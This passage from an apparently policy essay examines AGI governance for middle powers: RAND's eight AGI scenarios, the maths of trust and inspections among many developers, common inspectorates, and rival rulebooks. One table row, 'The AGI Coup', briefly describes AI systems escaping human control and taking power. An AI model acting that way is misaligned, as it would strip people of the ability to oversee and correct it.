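The RAND report *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2025) looks further ahead, with eight scenarios in which the world either builds AGI or stops before building it. The scenarios draw on a review of existing research and interviews with 26 experts. They describe deliberately extreme outcomes, so they are not forecasts.

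The scenarios differ in whether one actor or several lead AGI development, and in whether AGI strengthens the United States, strengthens its adversaries, weakens both or never arrives. The last column is an inference, because the report describes outcomes mainly from the American point of view.

| Scenario | What happens | Effect on middle powers |
|---|---|---|
| **Several developers** | | |
| Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads | The US and its allies share a lead and deny chips to rivals | Allies gain, others may lose access |
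| Cold War 2 | The US and China build roughly equal AGI | Both leaders court them and try to lock them in |
| The Wild Frontier | AGI is cheap and spreads to states, companies and criminals | They can build AGI, but so can their enemies |
| The Corked Bottle | An accident leads to a treaty, which both leaders secretly evade | They gain time but remain exposed to cheating |
| **One leading developer** | | |
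| The New '90s | The US controls the most advanced AGI | They depend on American decisions about access |
| Authoritarian Advantage | AGI favours China's system of government | China gains influence over them, and US alliances weaken |
| The AGI Coup | AI systems escape human control and take power | They lose, as everyone does |
| Mushroom Cloud Computing | China fears falling behind for good and threatens force | Taiwan and its neighbours face war |

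Decentralised development does not always help middle powers. The report classes "Cold War 2" as decentralised, but AGI remains so expensive in that scenario that only the United States and China lead. In "The Wild Frontier", AGI is cheap enough for Canada or South Korea to build, but a criminal group can have it too.

Middle powers do best in the scenario where democracies form a coalition. In that scenario, European and Japanese developers have their own AGI, and the allies jointly control exports of the chips needed to make more. Pavel and colleagues warn that disputes among allies could make such a coalition impossible. A split into several blocs would involve these disputes, so it could give middle powers more independence but also rule out the scenario that suits them best.

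### More developers to trust and check

A middle power that becomes a serious AI developer has more to lose from restraint. If the Canadian government puts money into Cohere, it will have a financial reason to oppose limits that reduce the company's value. A low ceiling on all training runs could hurt a company that makes business software, though a ban on ASI would barely affect it. The multinational partnership in the Oxford blueprint would give all its members a similar financial interest.

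More developers also make restraint harder to justify. In the trust dilemma described earlier, a state should hold back only if it is confident enough that all its rivals will too. The table below is based on the same payoffs and the assumption that rivals decide independently. It also shows how the number of inspections grows. With n developers, there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, and twice as many inspections if the members of each pair inspect each other.

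| Developers | Confidence needed in each rival | Pairs | Inspections if each checks every other | Inspections by a common body |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11% | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | 58% | 10 | 20 | 5 |
| 10 | 78% | 45 | 90 | 10 |

The confidence figures are probably too high for a world with a few large developers and many small ones, because cheating by a small developer would be less dangerous. Still, an agreement that worked with two developers could fail with ten, even if all ten were as trustworthy as those two.

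A common inspectorate would cut the number of inspections from 90 to ten. Each developer would admit one foreign team instead of nine, so it would also have fewer chances to lose secrets. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does a similar job for nuclear material.

States would want to keep their own intelligence services watching for violations even if a common inspectorate existed, because a government that fooled or bribed the inspectorate would deceive every state that relied on it. The inspectorate would also have to be much better than any single team to match several working independently. If nine such teams each had a 20 per cent chance of finding a violation, at least one would find it 87 per cent of the time (1 − 0.8⁹). In RAND's "Corked Bottle" scenario, checks are patchy, so governments look for indirect signs of cheating, such as sudden scientific breakthroughs or unusual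 economic growth.

Fragmentation would also make a common inspectorate harder to create, because the blocs would have no forum to set one up. Each bloc could instead run its own inspectorate, and the inspectorates could check one another's work. With ten developers spread across three blocs, this would require ten inspections of developers and checks between three pairs of inspectorates.

### More freedom to start, less to offer

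A middle power that depends less on the United States risks less by displeasing it. In a February essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, Franklin (2026) argues that the rift between the United States and Europe could help European governments talk to China about AI safety. Beijing had good reason to distrust a British proposal after Britain joined AUKUS, a 2021 defence pact with the United States and Australia. Franklin expects China to listen to Europeans more seriously, but not to treat them as allies.

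This freedom may not be enough to make seeking an agreement worthwhile. Under the rule from the previous section, trying makes sense if q × B is greater than L. With the invented figures for the present rivalry, the value of trying is 5 (0.2 × 50 − 5). If fragmentation reduced the loss of favour (L) to 2 but also halved the chance of success (q), the value would fall to 3 (0.1 × 50 − 2). A state that also had to give up 5 by restraining its own developer would do better not to try.

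An initiator could improve its chances of reaching an agreement by starting with a small group. If each government independently has a 90 per cent chance of accepting a text, the chance that all of them accept is 73 per cent for three governments but only 35 per cent for ten. The 186 technology agreements in the Quincy Institute's database suggest that small groups are easy to form, at least when members expect to profit. But if ten countries had equally capable developers, an agreement among three would leave 70 per cent of frontier development unrestrained, so its value would depend largely on whether others joined later.

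### Building blocks or rival rulebooks

The Lowy Institute's *Making the “middle power moment” matter* describes a small group that hopes to grow. In May 2026, 17 countries launched common principles for protecting undersea cables and pipelines. Neither the United States nor China took part, but the initiative is open to new members. Officials will not settle its work plan until January 2027, so the group has not yet shown that it can do more than state principles. The article also quotes the institute's own Asia Power Index, which describes the "middle power moment" in the region as still "largely rhetorical".

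A nuclear agreement between Argentina and Brazil provides stronger evidence. In 1991 the two countries, which had distrusted each other's nuclear programmes, set up a joint agency to inspect them. Neither belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty at the time. Later that year they signed an agreement with the IAEA that connected their inspections to the worldwide system, and both had joined the treaty by 1998. They could do this partly because the IAEA already existed and used similar methods. AI has no such body for a small group of countries to connect to.

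Franklin hopes for a similar sequence in AI, in which middle powers and China agree on safety measures and a later American government joins them to repair its relationships. But an American president might instead reject the measures because China helped write them.

Bego gives reasons to expect rival rulebooks. A country that only buys AI can influence it mainly through regulation. One that builds AI can also influence it through its products, so its government has a reason to write standards that suit its own companies and keep competitors out. Bego also sees few incentives for countries to write global rules for a technology that many of them regard as the key to power. Rival rulebooks could form around the American-led Pax Silica and China's WAICO, with a third in Europe.

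Separate rulebooks may also become harder to replace over time. Suppose a common rulebook would bring each bloc a benefit of 6, and the burden of switching to it is 2 today. If companies and officials invest so much in their own system that this burden grows by 1 each year, switching stops being worthwhile after four years. A crisis could raise the value of common rules and make switching worthwhile again, but governments would have to rewrite their systems during the crisis.

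How easily blocs can merge their rules depends on what the rules cover. A shared definition of an AI incident, or a common way to measure the computing power used in a training run, is useful to any bloc and gives no company much of an advantage. Franklin's proposal for cooperation on incident response is of this kind, but Franklin also proposes mandatory rules for any developer that wants access to a market. If Europe, India and China each based such rules on their own tests, a developer might have to pass three sets, and companies would lobby each government to keep its own.

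The agreement that Conjecture and ControlAI propose would face a similar problem. Its trade restrictions are meant to make outsiders join, but if several blocs set up such agreements, they would restrict trade with each other and become more divided. A small group could reduce this risk by publishing its testing methods, accepting equivalent tests from other blocs and stating in advance what countries must do to join. China or the United States could then adopt the methods before deciding whether to join.
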